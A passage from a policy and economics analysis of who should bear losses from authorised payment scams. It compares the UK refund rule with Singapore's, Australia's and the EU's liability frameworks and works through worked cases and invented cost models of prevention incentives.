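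The man in Case B made several payments in one scam, so his bank can deduct only one excess and he gets back £39,900. If he paid £30,000 into an account at one bank and £10,000 into one at another, the first would owe £14,962.50 and the second £4,987.50. His bank had three months to question him, so it is more likely than the bank in Case A to have given a specific warning, and he is more likely to have dismissed one. He discovered the fraud when he tried to withdraw his profits. If he had left them to grow for 14 months after his last payment, his claim would have been too late and the banks would owe him nothing.

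Now suppose the fake investment firm tells him to open an account in his own name at a crypto exchange. He transfers the £40,000 there, buys cryptocurrency and sends it to an address that the scammers give him. The advert, the lies and the loss are the same, but he has no right to a refund, because his bank sent the money to an account he controlled and the payment that reached the criminals did not pass through Faster Payments or CHAPS.

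The result might differ if the scammers had opened the exchange account and he could not use it himself. Under the *FPS Reimbursement Rules*, even an account in the customer's name counts as his own only if he can access it and make payments from it. If he could do both, he would have to persuade the ombudsman that his bank was at fault.

The exclusion follows from the Act, which required the regulator to deal with Faster Payments but not crypto. It is hard to defend as fair to the two men, and it gives criminals a reason to send victims through an exchange, because the victim's bank then has less to lose if it fails to stop the first transfer.

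### Scams that begin elsewhere

Banks complain that they are paying for crimes that start on other companies' services. Losses to authorised scams in the first half of 2026 were 22% higher than a year earlier, and Business Quarter reports that UK Finance responded by calling for stronger duties on technology and telecoms firms. In Case B, the banks pay £19,950 each, while the social platform pays nothing and keeps whatever it charged for the advert. Some of those Frontier Economics consulted argued that the rule may therefore miss the firms best placed to reduce fraud.

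The regulator agrees with part of this. In *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, published with the evaluation in July 2026, its managing director, David Geale, called for "a step-change in the approach taken by tech firms and telcos". But he maintained that refunds were working, and the regulator did not offer to reduce the banks' share. It promised instead to publish figures on the platforms that fraudsters use most. It can put public pressure on social media companies this way, but it cannot make them contribute to refunds because its powers cover only payment systems. *Payments View* (2026), a newsletter for payment companies from the law firm Simmons & Simmons, expected some in the industry to view the results less favourably.

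The banks' complaint that scams start on platforms is a good reason to make platforms share the cost, but a poor reason to return the cost to the customer, who did not start the scam either. The sending bank could still question the payment, and the receiving bank could still refuse to keep a money mule as a customer. Banks cannot take down the advert, however, and a platform that bears none of the loss has less reason to do so.

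### Who runs the rule now

The Payment Systems Regulator still sets the refund terms. Pay.UK writes them into the Faster Payments rulebook and monitors whether banks comply, and the Bank of England does the same for CHAPS. HM Treasury's *A Streamlined Approach to Payment Systems Regulation Consultation Response* says the government is merging the regulator into the Financial Conduct Authority and hopes this will reduce duplication. Geale already holds a senior post at both regulators. The Payment Systems Regulator says a bill introduced in May 2026 would transfer its functions while preserving their substance. The refund rule should therefore survive the move. The bill had left the Lords and was before the Commons in late November, according to the UK Parliament's page on the *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026).

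The regulator set out a timetable for changing the rule in its *APP scams policy roadmap* in July 2026. It planned to consult on proposals in December 2026 and publish its decision in May 2027, with any changes taking effect within six months. The consultation is due to cover claims banks cannot settle within 35 business days, and "returns from investment", which probably means the small profits scammers sometimes pay out to keep a victim investing. The regulator is also considering clearer guidance on the standard of caution, civil disputes and transfers between a customer's own accounts.

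It planned to talk to banks and consumer groups over the summer about certain investment scams and the 13-month limit. A longer limit would help people who, like the man in Case B, believe for months that their money is growing. The roadmap does not mention raising the £85,000 cap or extending refunds to cryptocurrency payments.

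## The case for charging firms that failed to stop the scam, including platforms

The UK makes banks pay for most scams whether or not they did anything wrong. Another approach sets duties for each kind of firm that scammers use, and makes a firm that breaches its duties pay for the loss. If every firm met its duties, the customer normally bears the loss. Singapore has had such a rule since December 2024, and most of Australia's version starts in 2027. The EU is close to adopting a law that combines this approach with automatic refunds for one kind of scam.

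Supporters think it is fairer to charge a firm for its own failures than for every crime that passes through its systems. The firm also knows it can avoid liability by taking the precautions the law requires. This approach can also cover firms that never handle the money. A social platform can check who is buying an advert, so it seems reasonable to charge it when it fails to do so. It would be odd to make the platform refund everyone who lost money after using it, because it cannot see what its users pay or to whom.

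### Where scams begin

UK Finance attributes 69% of British cases to online platforms, but those cases account for only 30% of the money lost. Calls and texts over telecoms networks account for 12% of cases and 31% of losses, so the average scam that starts with a call or text costs its victim about six times as much as one that starts online. Purchase scams probably explain much of the difference, since most are small and begin with an online listing, whereas criminals who pose as bank staff usually phone.

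The remaining 19% of cases, which account for 39% of the losses, started in some other way or had no clear origin. Duties on platforms and telecoms firms may do little about those. The figures also cover only the first contact, and a scam can use several services, as Mark's did.

Platforms can also earn money from scams. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had internally projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16bn, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and too broad. Even if the true figure is much smaller, a platform loses revenue when it removes these adverts.

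Like UK Finance, Australia's banks want other industries to share the burden. The Australian Banking Association's *ABA statement on Scam Prevention Framework* (2026) calls for "an ecosystem approach" that puts prevention first and makes Australia "a less, not more attractive target for scammers". The second phrase is probably a warning against generous refunds. Banks have an obvious interest in this argument, because they would pay much less under a rule based on breaches than under the UK's rule. But the figures on where scams begin support part of it.

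### Singapore

Singapore's government announced its plan in February 2022, after scammers took S$13.7m from some 800 customers of the bank OCBC, or about S$17,000 each, according to Mothership's *S'pore banks & telcos may have to share losses of scams* (2023). The resulting Shared Responsibility Framework, which took effect on 16 December 2024, is a set of guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which regulates banks, and the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates telecoms. The guidelines apply to banks, some payment firms and mobile network operators, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Shared Responsibility Framework for FIs, Telcos, and consumers for phishing scams* (2024).

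Most of the duties are specific. A bank must wait 12 hours after a customer sets up a new digital security token (the phone software that approves payments) before it allows high-risk actions such as adding a payee. It must alert her immediately to those actions and to outgoing payments, and let her report fraud at any hour and freeze her own account. Reed Smith's *Singapore to implement shared responsibility framework for phishing scams* (2024) notes that, after public consultation, the regulators added a duty to watch for fraud. Mobile operators must block texts that display an organisation's name but do not come through an authorised channel, and filter out texts with known malicious links.

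The guidelines set a fixed order for deciding who pays, which the regulators call a "waterfall":

1. If the bank breached any of its duties, it bears the whole loss.
2. If the bank met its duties but the mobile operator did not, the operator bears the whole loss.
3. If both met their duties, the customer bears it.

This order avoids arguments about what percentage each firm should pay. But the bank pays everything if both firms breached their duties, so an operator that let a fake text through pays only if the bank met all of its duties under the guidelines. Operators therefore have a weaker financial incentive to meet their own duties when banks breach theirs more often.

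IMDA's *Shared Responsibility Framework for phishing scams* (2023) describes the framework as a way to share losses from "unauthorised transactions arising from phishing scams", which excludes authorised payment scams. Typically, the victim follows a link to a fake bank website and enters her details, which the thief uses to make the payment. Deloitte says the framework also excludes non-digital scams and those that rely on malicious software.

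Even a phishing victim who never approved the payment bears the whole loss under the framework if her bank sent every alert and her mobile operator filtered its texts. Under US law, she would get back almost everything if she reported the theft promptly.

### Australia

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework became law in February 2025 and covers authorised payments. It applies six principles to every firm in its scope: governance, prevention, detection, reporting, disruption and response. A minister can add detailed codes for each sector, as the Australian Treasury (2026) explains in its notes on a draft code.

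In May 2026 the government named banking, telecoms and parts of the digital platform industry as the first sectors. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Stage 1 of the Scams Prevention Framework* (2026) describes the draft codes that followed, one set for banks and platforms and another for telecoms firms. The Federal Register of Legislation's *Competition and Consumer (Scams Prevention Framework—Regulated Sectors) Designation 2026* (2026) includes instant messaging services, which matters because scammers often move their victims from a public advert to a private chat. Detecting scams there may involve examining private messages, and the Australian Treasury (2026) asked in its consultation guide whether the drafts struck the right balance between regulation and privacy.

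The framework has some large gaps. Proposals published in November 2025 left out dating apps and online marketplaces, according to *Australian Scam Prevention Framework*, an analysis by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, an industry group. Romance scams often begin on dating apps, and purchase scams, the most common kind in the UK, often begin on marketplaces.

Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Developing the Scams Prevention Framework* (2026) says firms must take "reasonable steps" against scams. The maximum civil penalty is A$50m for each contravention, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2026). These penalties are separate from compensation and do not depend on a victim's complaint. A platform might not change its systems to avoid paying one customer A$10,000, but a fine could be thousands of times larger.

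A victim who wants compensation starts by complaining to the firms involved. If their answers don't satisfy her, she can go to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, a free and independent service. ASIC's *Scams Prevention Framework*, a page from Australia's financial markets regulator, says the authority will be the only outside body to handle these complaints against banks, telecoms firms and digital platforms, all of which had to join by 1 September 2026. If each industry had its own complaints body, a victim could spend months being told that another firm was to blame. She can also sue for damages.

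In May 2026 the government also proposed to compensate victims automatically for losses under A$3,000, as Baker McKenzie's *Australia scams prevention draft code and rules released* (2026) reports. Firms would have to verify the loss but would not have to fully investigate whether anyone had breached a duty.

Most of the duties start on 31 March 2027, and ASIC expects more by the end of that year. It will be some time before anyone knows how complaints staff and judges interpret "reasonable steps".

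### The European Union

Current EU law generally gives payers a right to a refund only for unauthorised payments. The new Payment Services Regulation would change this, but it was not yet law in early November 2026. The European Commission proposed it in June 2023, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents member states' governments, agreed on the main terms in November 2025. Parliament's economic committee approved the deal by 50 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026).

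The Council formally adopted its position on 29 October 2026, by 27 votes to 0. According to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026), the text still needed a second reading in Parliament, signature and publication, and the committee's chair had said she would recommend accepting it unamended. Rejection therefore looks unlikely.

The agreed text appears in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Most of it applies 21 months after the law enters into force, and the rules on checking payees' names apply after 27 months. If the EU publishes the law in January 2027, most of it will apply from the autumn of 2028. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue*, a newswire report on the Council's vote, gives a slightly shorter period of 18 to 21 months from publication.

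#### Refunds when the scammer poses as the bank

The regulation gives a consumer a full refund if a fraudster pretends to be her bank and manipulates her into making a payment. The fraudster must have used a channel "attributed to" the bank, such as its phone number, email address or website, and a fake copy of the website counts. The consumer must tell her bank and the police without undue delay. Her bank then has 15 business days to refund her or explain why it refuses.

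A consumer can get a refund even if her bank was not at fault, so this part of the law is closer to the UK refund rule than to Singapore's framework. It has no excess and no cap. She loses the refund if her bank proves that she was grossly negligent, a term the text defines much as the UK regulator does. The preamble lists circumstances to consider, including how new and complex the fraud was, whether she had fallen for the same type before and whether the bank gave her a clear and specific warning.

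In 2024 Parliament wanted to extend the refund to scams in which the criminal posed as another public or private body. The final text omits this, so a customer deceived by a caller who claims to be a police officer or a tax official is not entitled to the refund. The preamble says that refunding every fraud would be "disproportionate and financially very costly" for payment firms and might make customers less vigilant. These are arguments against broad refunds in general, and they do not justify protecting a customer who believes a fake police officer less than one who believes a fake bank employee. A better reason for the distinction may be that a bank can do more to protect its own phone number and website than to stop criminals misusing those of the police.

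Governments may give customers more generous refund rights, so protection could still vary between countries. Seven years after the law enters into force, the Commission must review how far the refund should extend.

#### Liability for poor fraud controls

For other scams, a customer's refund depends on whether the banks monitored the payment. The sending bank must monitor each payment before executing it, and the receiving bank must do so before making the money available. If the sending bank cannot show the customer that both banks did this, it must refund her.

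A sending bank must also suspend a payment if it has "objectively justified reasons" to suspect fraud, and it bears the loss if it doesn't. Neither an unusual payment nor a failed name check is enough by itself to justify suspicion. The receiving bank may return money that it has good reason to think is the proceeds of fraud, and must do so when the evidence is "clear and incontrovertible".

The banks bear the burden of proof in each of these cases, and a customer forfeits her refund only if she acted fraudulently. A grossly negligent customer could therefore lose the automatic refund for bank impersonation but still recover the money if her bank ignored signs of fraud.

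The law also slows some steps that scammers rely on. If a customer raises her spending limit online, her bank must by default wait four hours before applying the change, so that a scammer cannot talk her into raising the limit and emptying her account in one phone call. She can shorten the delay or opt out of it, but the bank must also wait before applying that change.

#### What platforms and telecoms firms owe

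René Repasi, who led the European Parliament's work on the regulation, called the deal "a win for the Parliament" because platforms would have to reimburse banks "in certain cases". According to the Parliament's *Payment services deal*, a platform that is told about fraudulent content and fails to remove it must repay the bank that refunded the victim.

The legal text is narrower. A bank can recover its money from a platform only if the bank refunded the customer for an unauthorised payment or under the rule on bank impersonation. Suppose a bank reports a fake copy of its website to the company hosting it, but the page stays online. If customers then lose money through the page and the bank refunds them, the host must repay the bank. If the page instead advertises a fake investment firm, the host owes the bank nothing under this rule, even if it ignored repeated reports.

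Very large platforms and search engines must also ask anyone who advertises a regulated financial service for a licence number or similar proof. They must make their best efforts to check this evidence before running the advert, and must refuse advertisers who supply none. Banks can't recover a refund from a platform just because it skipped the check.

Telecoms firms must take measures to stop criminals from using their services for impersonation, including the display of false phone numbers. But the regulation gives banks no specific right to recover refunds from a telecoms firm that fails to do so. The Commission must report within five years on whether the duties on telecoms firms and platforms have improved cooperation with banks, and whether those duties need to be stronger.

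### Cases A and B under the three laws

Suppose the two cases happened in each place once its law applied, with the same sums in local currency.

| | Case A: call from "the bank", 10,000 | Case B: celebrity investment advert, 40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Customer bears the loss | Customer bears the loss |
| Australia | Her bank or a telecoms firm pays if it breached a duty | His bank or the platform pays if it breached a duty |
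| EU | Her bank refunds everything if the caller used the bank's number and she was not grossly negligent | Banks pay only if they ignored strong signs of fraud or failed to monitor the payments |

Both Singaporean customers approved their own payments, so the framework does not help them. Even if the man in Case B had not approved his, a social platform would owe him nothing, because the framework covers only financial firms and mobile operators.

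In Australia, the woman in Case A would have to ask what each firm could reasonably have done. If the caller displayed her bank's number, she might argue that the telecoms firm should have blocked the call. She might also argue that her bank should have held a large payment to a new payee whose name did not match. Both firms could reply that they had followed their codes, and if the complaints authority agreed, she would lose all A$10,000. The man in Case B could also claim against the platform, which must take reasonable steps to prevent and detect scams. If the platform sold an advert to an investment firm that does not exist, it would have to explain how it had met that duty.

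In the EU, much depends on the number shown on the woman's phone. If it was her bank's, she should get back the full €10,000. If the caller used an unknown mobile number and merely said he worked for her bank, it is doubtful whether he used a channel "attributed to" the bank. She may then have to rely on the rules about monitoring and suspicion, although the lie and the loss are the same. If her bank refunds her, it can recover money from the receiving bank only if that bank was responsible. The regulation does not split the cost equally between the two banks, as the UK's rules do.

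The fraudsters in Case B never pretended to be the man's bank, so he has no automatic refund. His best argument is that his bank had reason to suspect fraud but let the payments through. Suppose he paid in four instalments of €10,000, and after the second his bank learned from another bank that the receiving account belonged to a suspected mule. His bank should then have suspended the third and fourth payments, and would owe him €20,000 if it did not. He would probably lose the first €20,000.

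If his bank did suspend a payment and question him, he would probably vouch for the firm. The regulation then leaves the bank to decide whether to proceed. A bank that made a genuine assessment and allowed the payment could argue that it had met its duty, and a victim coached well by the scammers would then bear the loss.

The platform would owe his bank nothing, because any refund would fall outside the two rules that let banks recover money from platforms. The platform should have asked the supposed investment firm for a licence number, which might have prevented the scam. But the scammers could have copied a real firm's number, or presented the advert as a news story about the celebrity so that it did not appear to offer a financial service.

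### Can a victim prove a breach?

Supporters of automatic refunds object that a victim rarely has the records to prove a breach. The man in Case B, for instance, doesn't know how the platform vetted its advertiser. Victims may therefore receive less compensation than breach-based rules entitle them to, especially when several firms can blame one another.

The EU's answer is to make banks prove that they complied. This should work well against a bank that did nothing, but it is easier to prove that monitoring took place than that it was effective. A bank can produce a computer log proving that software checked a payment before it was sent, even if the bank had set the software to flag too few payments. A bank with weak software will also find fewer "objectively justified reasons" to suspect fraud, and so will have to suspend fewer payments. The regulation limits this problem by requiring banks'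 systems to take account of certain factors, including known fraud scenarios, but it leaves banks a lot of discretion.

Singapore's regulators chose duties that are mostly easy to check, such as sending an alert. Australia requires firms to take "reasonable steps", which are much harder to assess. A victim there will probably get the best help from the complaints authority, which is free and can consider her bank and the platform together.

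The proposed automatic payments would spare many Australians the problem entirely. The A$3,000 threshold is worth roughly £1,500, more than twice the average loss in a British purchase scam. For small losses, though, this amounts to a refund rule and abandons the principle that firms should pay only for their own failures. The threshold would also be awkward, since someone who lost A$2,900 would get her money back quickly while someone who lost A$3,100 might wait for an investigation and could get nothing.

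### Do fixed duties go out of date?

Criminals can change their methods faster than governments can change the law. Singapore's duties on mobile operators cover text messages, so a fraudster can avoid them by using a messaging app or making a phone call. A bank that has met all its required duties also has little financial reason to do more, unlike one that must refund victims regardless of fault.

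Governments can respond by writing general duties and putting the detail in codes that are easier to amend. Australia has done this, and its minister can update a sector's code without Parliament amending the Act. Singapore uses guidelines, and its general duty to watch for fraud is less likely to become obsolete than a rule about links in texts. The EU will find it harder to adapt. Most of its regulation will probably not apply until more than five years after the Commission proposed it, and the first full review of who qualifies for a refund is due several years after that.

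Breaches of general duties are harder to prove than breaches of specific ones. A victim can easily show that a bank failed to wait 12 hours, but may struggle to show that it failed to take reasonable steps against a new kind of scam. A sensible law probably needs both kinds of duty, with the specific ones in a document that a regulator can revise quickly.

### Can liability reach an advert that has already gone?

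The EU's rule for platforms draws on the Digital Services Act, its main law on online services. Under that Act, a platform is generally not liable for illegal content it does not know about, provided it acts quickly once it finds out. A scam advert may run for only a day or two. The man in Case B discovers the fraud after three months, and by the time his bank reports the advert, the scammers have replaced it with another. So the platform can remove every advert reported to it and still show each new one to thousands of users.

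Faster reporting would help. The regulation requires banks to notify platforms without undue delay when a fraud starts with online content, and the largest platforms to set up dedicated channels for communicating with banks. A bank that hears from one victim in the first few hours could help protect others. Banks can also apply to become "trusted flaggers", whose reports platforms must treat as a priority. But reporting doesn't help the first victims, and investment scams are particularly slow to come to light.

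Checks on advertisers are more promising, because they take place before anyone sees the advert. Australia's duties to prevent and detect scams likewise do not depend on a victim's report. The objection therefore holds against the EU's liability rule, but not against charging platforms in general. If the EU made a platform repay banks whenever it sold an advert to an unlicensed investment firm without checking, the platform would have to pay however briefly the advert had run.

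## Which party can prevent a scam most cheaply

Most parties to this dispute argue that somebody else could have stopped the scam more easily. American banks point to the customer, and British banks point to the platform. *Shared Liability*, a paper from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, points to the banks, arguing that platforms and telecoms firms cannot see or control payments. These are partly claims about cost. Economists call the party that could have prevented a loss most cheaply the "least-cost avoider", and often advise making that party pay.

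Robert Cooter and Edward Rubin applied this idea to payments in a 1987 Texas Law Review article, using three principles: loss spreading (give the loss to whoever can best absorb it), loss reduction (give it to whoever can prevent it) and loss imposition (choose rules that are cheap to apply). They concluded that if only the bank can take precautions, it should bear the loss whether or not it was at fault. If the customer can also take precautions, the two should share the loss, "with a relatively low limit on the consumer portion", as quoted in Facciolo's *Unauthorized Payment Transactions and Who Should Bear the Losses*. Cooter and Rubin wanted no inquiry into negligence, which fits their third principle because arguing about carelessness is expensive.

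The $50 limit in US law and the £100 excess in the UK look much like this advice. But Cooter and Rubin were writing about unauthorised payments and considered two parties, while at least four can help to prevent an authorised scam.

### A simple model

Suppose the customer, the sending bank, the receiving bank and the platform can each spend money on prevention. (The customer mostly spends time, and passes up some honest offers that look suspicious.) Call their spending x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄. Let L be the amount at stake and p the chance that the scam succeeds, which falls as any of them spends more. Society wants the lowest value of

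x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + pL

which is the total cost of prevention plus the expected loss. Refunds do not appear in this sum, because they move money from one party to another without using any up. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Fighting authorised push payment fraud* (2023), its cost-benefit analysis of the UK rule, likewise treats refunds as in a sense a transfer and concentrates on other effects.

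A party that bears a share s of the loss considers only its own costs, x + spL. It stops spending on prevention when another pound would save it only one pound. That pound would reduce total losses by 1/s pounds, so a bank that bears half the loss stops when another pound would still prevent £2 of losses.

Suppose that only the receiving bank can prevent scams, and that spending £x million reduces expected losses to £100m ÷ (1 + x). If the bank bears the whole loss, it spends £9m and losses fall to £10m, so spending and losses total £19m. If it bears half, it spends about £6.1m and the total rises to £20.2m. If it bears a quarter, it spends £4m and the total is £24m. Cutting the bank's share from the whole loss to half adds only about £1.2m to the total, because the £2.9m it no longer spends would have prevented only about £4.1m of losses. The increase can be larger when a safeguard is all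 or nothing, or when several parties could stop the same scam.

The economist Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* compares systems that depend on the sum of everyone's efforts, on the strongest effort or on the weakest. When efforts add up, one party does all the work and the others rely on it. The best result then comes from making the party with the lowest costs pay for everything. Citing the legal economist Steven Shavell, Varian warns that this advice is correct only in rather special circumstances. Scams only partly meet them, because although any one party can stop a scam, each sees different scams. A social platform, for example, can do nothing about the phone call in Case A.

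### Four rules compared

In this example, which uses invented figures, criminals make 1,000 scam attempts a year on a group of customers, and each would take £1,000 if nobody did anything. Each party can buy one safeguard, which stops a fixed share of the scams that would otherwise succeed. The cost of each safeguard includes the trouble it causes honest customers.

| Party | Safeguard | Yearly cost | Scams it stops |
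|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Check the payee's story independently | £150,000 | 20% |
| Sending bank | Hold and question unusual payments | £200,000 | 50% |
| Receiving bank | Screen new accounts | £60,000 | 30% |
| Platform | Check advertisers | £50,000 | 20% |

The combined cost of safeguards and losses is lowest with only the three firms' safeguards, which cost £310,000. With these in place, 28% of attempts succeed (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8), so losses are £280,000 and the total is £590,000. Adding the customers' checks would prevent another £56,000 of losses but cost £150,000.

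If the **customer pays**, the firms do nothing. Customers do make those checks, because without other safeguards the checks save £200,000. The total is £950,000.

If the **sending bank pays**, it spends £200,000 to save £500,000. Nobody else spends anything, and the total is £700,000.

If the two banks split scam losses equally, the receiving bank screens accounts, because screening costs £60,000 and saves it at least £75,000. That leaves £700,000 in scam losses. The sending bank could prevent half of them with a safeguard that costs £200,000, but it doesn't, because it would save only its own share, £175,000. The total cost of scams and screening is therefore £760,000.

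Under **liability for breach of duty**, the law requires each firm to buy its safeguard. If only one firm fails to do so, it pays the whole remaining loss, so each firm finds it cheaper to comply. The total cost is £590,000, of which customers bear £280,000.

Under the equal split, criminals get more money when the receiving bank can screen accounts than when it can't. If it couldn't, the sending bank would save £250,000 by questioning payments, so it would question them, and criminals would get £500,000. Once the receiving bank screens, the sending bank stops questioning payments and criminals get £700,000. Cheng (2005) argues in *Redundancy and Reliability* that adding people who could each do a job can make a system less reliable, because they rely on one another. Dividing the loss by relative carelessness may not solve the problem. *The Uneasy Case of Multiple Injurers' Liability* (2014),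 a law article, argues that this approach can also lead to free riding or to wasteful attempts to shift the bill.

The example also shows that "cheapest preventer" can mean two things. The receiving bank prevents £5 of losses for each pound it spends, while the sending bank prevents £2.50. But if one party has to bear every loss, the sending bank is the better choice because it can stop more scams. Making the receiving bank bear every loss would give a total of £760,000.

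#### Why the duty rule looks so good

Varian shows that a rule based on due care can lead each party to make the right effort, however their efforts combine, if the court sets the standard correctly. In the example, the legal standard requires exactly the safeguards worth buying and a firm that skips one is always caught, but neither can be safely assumed.

Suppose victims can prove only some breaches. The sending bank saves £200,000 by skipping its safeguard and risks a bill of £560,000, so it complies only if it expects to pay at least 36% of that bill. For the other two firms, the threshold is about 15%. If victims could prove only one breach in ten, all three firms would skip their safeguards and the total would be £950,000, the same as if customers had no claim.

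The standard of care can also be too low. US law on forged cheques measures a bank's care against the reasonable commercial standards of its area, and Facciolo observes that this lets banks define ordinary care themselves. If a scam law did the same, a bank could skip a worthwhile safeguard as long as its competitors did too.

The lowest total also doesn't determine who should bear the remaining losses. In the total, £1,000 taken from a pensioner counts the same as £1,000 spread over a million accounts, which ignores the principle of loss spreading. Someone who gives that principle weight might accept the sending-bank rule's extra £110,000 to spare victims the loss. The law might avoid this trade-off by requiring all three safeguards, enforcing them with fines and also making banks refund victims. The total in this example would still be £590,000.

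### When attempts become cheaper

Now suppose new technology makes each attempt cheaper and criminals make 2,000 attempts instead of 1,000, while the safeguards cost the same.

| Rule | Total with 1,000 attempts | Total with 2,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | £950,000 | £1,750,000 |
| Sending bank pays | £700,000 | £1,200,000 |
| Equal split between banks | £760,000 | £960,000 |
| Breach of duty, fully enforced | £590,000 | £870,000 |

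The split refund rule now ranks above the rule that makes the sending bank pay for everything. Under the split, the sending bank's half of the losses it could prevent is now £350,000, so both banks buy their safeguards. When the sending bank pays for everything, the receiving bank still has no reason to screen accounts. The other rankings stay the same, and the platform spends nothing under every rule except the last, however many scams pass through it.

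This reversal depends on the safeguards having fixed costs. Software that scores payments might cost little more when scam attempts double, but staff who phone customers would cost about twice as much. If every cost doubled with the attempts, the ranking would not change.

Technology could also make scams more convincing. If customers' own checks stopped only 10% of attempts, the checks would save £100,000 but take £150,000 worth of effort. Sensible customers would then stop checking, and leaving the losses with them would not prevent any scams.

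So far the number of attempts has been the same under every liability rule, but criminals stop if an attempt costs more than it brings in. With all three firms' safeguards in place, the average attempt yields £280. If an attempt costs £300, criminals stop, and the firms pay only for their safeguards. If the cost falls to £250, scamming becomes profitable again and the losses return. Under the equal split with 1,000 attempts, each attempt yields £700, so criminals continue at either cost. A small fall in the cost of scamming can therefore increase losses most where safeguards had been just strong enough to deter criminals.

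Varian's model of an attacker and a defender has a similar tipping point. Each side compares the cost of its effort with what it stands to gain. The attacker gives up if the defender's ratio of cost to gain is lower than its own. If the defender's ratio is higher, the defender has to do everything it can and the attacker keeps attacking. So halving a bank's share of the loss shifts this comparison in criminals' favour by as much as halving their costs would.

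### Charging the platform

Exposure to fraud is concentrated on a few platforms, according to the trade body The Payments Association (2026). If so, a small number of good systems for checking advertisers might cover a large share of the adverts.

Platforms do not need to see payments to check advertisers, so ECIPE's objection that they cannot see payments does not apply to these checks. Spier and Van Loo (2024) argue that the economic case for shielding platforms from liability relies on an outdated view of what platforms can do, because automated monitoring is now feasible.

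Hua and Spier (2024), in *Holding Platforms Liable*, model a platform that charges businesses, some of them harmful, for access to its users. If the harmful businesses could pay for all the damage they did, there would be no need to make the platform pay. When they can't, a liable platform can raise its prices or spend money on finding and blocking them. Higher prices drive harmful businesses away only if they are less willing to pay than honest ones. Scammers are probably more willing, since they keep whatever they steal, so the platform would have to find and block them.

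Hua and Spier conclude that the best level of platform liability may be below the full harm that harmful businesses leave unpaid. A platform ignores what the businesses it blocks would have gained, so full liability could make it screen too aggressively. That argument counts a harmful business's profit as a benefit to society, which may be reasonable for a careless manufacturer but not for a thief. A better reason for limiting liability is that a platform worried about it also turns away honest advertisers.

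They generally recommend less liability for online marketplaces, where buyers can protect themselves by refusing to buy. A marketplace need not be liable if buyers can see how carefully it checks its sellers and bear the full harm of a bad purchase. But someone who buys concert tickets from a stranger usually doesn't know what checks the marketplace made.

Gudmundsson, Hougaard and Sethuraman (2024), in *Managing cascading disruptions through optimal liability assignment*, model how much each firm in a chain should pay when a failure spreads. Each firm depends on the one before, as in a supply chain, so when one fails, all those after it fail too. The obvious rule, making the first firm to fail pay for everything, can be extremely wasteful. In their proof, almost the whole loss falls at the end of the chain, and each firm spends nearly that much to avoid being the one that fails, so ten firms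 could together spend almost £10 to protect £1.

One proposed solution charges the first firm only for the harm its failure adds, given what the other firms would have done. Later firms bear some of the loss because they might have failed even if the first had not.

This only partly fits scams, because every firm in such a chain has to succeed, whereas any one firm can stop a scam. But the idea of charging a firm for the harm it adds still applies. In the example, a platform that skips its checks lets through another £200,000 of attempted scams, and the two banks' safeguards stop 65% of them, so the platform adds £70,000 to the loss. A charge of that size is enough to make it spend £50,000 on checks. If it had to pay the whole remaining loss, as a mobile operator may have to in Singapore, it would owe £350,000. The larger sum does no harm if the platform knows exactly what the law requires,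 but if it is unsure, it may refuse too many honest advertisers as a precaution.

### Who pays in the end

A liable firm can also change its prices. *Fraud, Investments and Liability Regimes in Payment Platforms* (Creti and Verdier, 2011) models a payment card run by a monopoly, where shops can invest in detecting thieves who use the card. When shops bear more of the fraud losses, they invest more in detection, but fewer of them accept the card.

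In one numerical example, shops bear all the fraud losses. As fraud becomes more common, the card company cuts the shops' fee to keep them from leaving and raises the cardholders' fee. For each extra pound of undetected fraud, the cardholders' fee rises by roughly 33p. By analogy, this supports the view that banks' other customers would help to pay for refunds.

When cardholders bear no losses, the card company in the main model puts as much of the loss as it can on shops, which is also best for society. This result can fail if the card company can also invest in detection, or if shops dislike risk, because a shop that fears losses does not necessarily spend more on preventing them.

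Creti and Verdier define fraud as the use of a card by someone other than its owner, so their model does not cover authorised scams. It also has no competing banks and no criminal posing as the shop. The closest equivalent to the shop in their model is probably the receiving bank, which can invest in screening or turn away risky customers. If liability makes banks turn people away, honest new businesses and recent immigrants could lose access to accounts. The four-rule example would not include this harm unless someone measured it.

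One finding gives some support to those who oppose making banks refund scam victims. If cardholders bear part of the losses, shops invest in detection even when they bear none, because safer payments attract more cardholders. A bank that owes no refunds might likewise fight scams to win customers, but only if customers can tell which banks do it well.

### What only data can settle

A small change in the invented figures can reverse a conclusion. If the sending bank's safeguard cost £170,000 instead of £200,000, the bank would buy it even under the equal split. With 1,000 attempts, the total cost would then be £580,000 under the split and £670,000 if the sending bank paid for everything. A government would need evidence, not just principles, to judge which of the two safeguard costs is more realistic.

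The most important missing figure is probably the cost of mistakenly blocking honest payments and adverts, which firms have an incentive to exaggerate and victims' groups have an incentive to ignore. The model also assumes that firms respond sensibly to the losses they bear and that customers take less care when they bear none. Both assumptions are about behaviour, as is the question of how far AI has lowered the cost of attempting a scam.

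The police may be able to prevent scams more cheaply than any of the four. *Disrupting the scammer lifecycle* (Tijani, Ghosh and Oloniiju, 2025) adapts a model of how diseases spread and fits it to Canadian fraud reports. In the model, the growth of scams depends overwhelmingly on how fast scammers are recruited, give up or go to jail, and much less on how easily victims are deceived. This result shows how sensitive one model is to its assumptions, so it is not strong evidence that more police would do better than more bank checks. But no liability rule makes the police bear any of the loss, and Cenfri warns that reimbursed victims may have less reason to help catch the criminal.

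## Whether refunds make customers careless or build trust

Opponents of refunds expect customers to take less care if a bank bears the loss. *The moral hazard of bailing out scam victims* (2025), a post on an economics blog, applies the argument to New Zealand, where banks announced in 2025 that they would refund victims up to NZ$500,000. The writer thinks even slightly less caution could let more scams succeed, but does not expect customers to become reckless. BEUC, an umbrella group of European consumer organisations, answers that nobody wants to lose money to a fraudster and then go through the trouble of reclaiming it.

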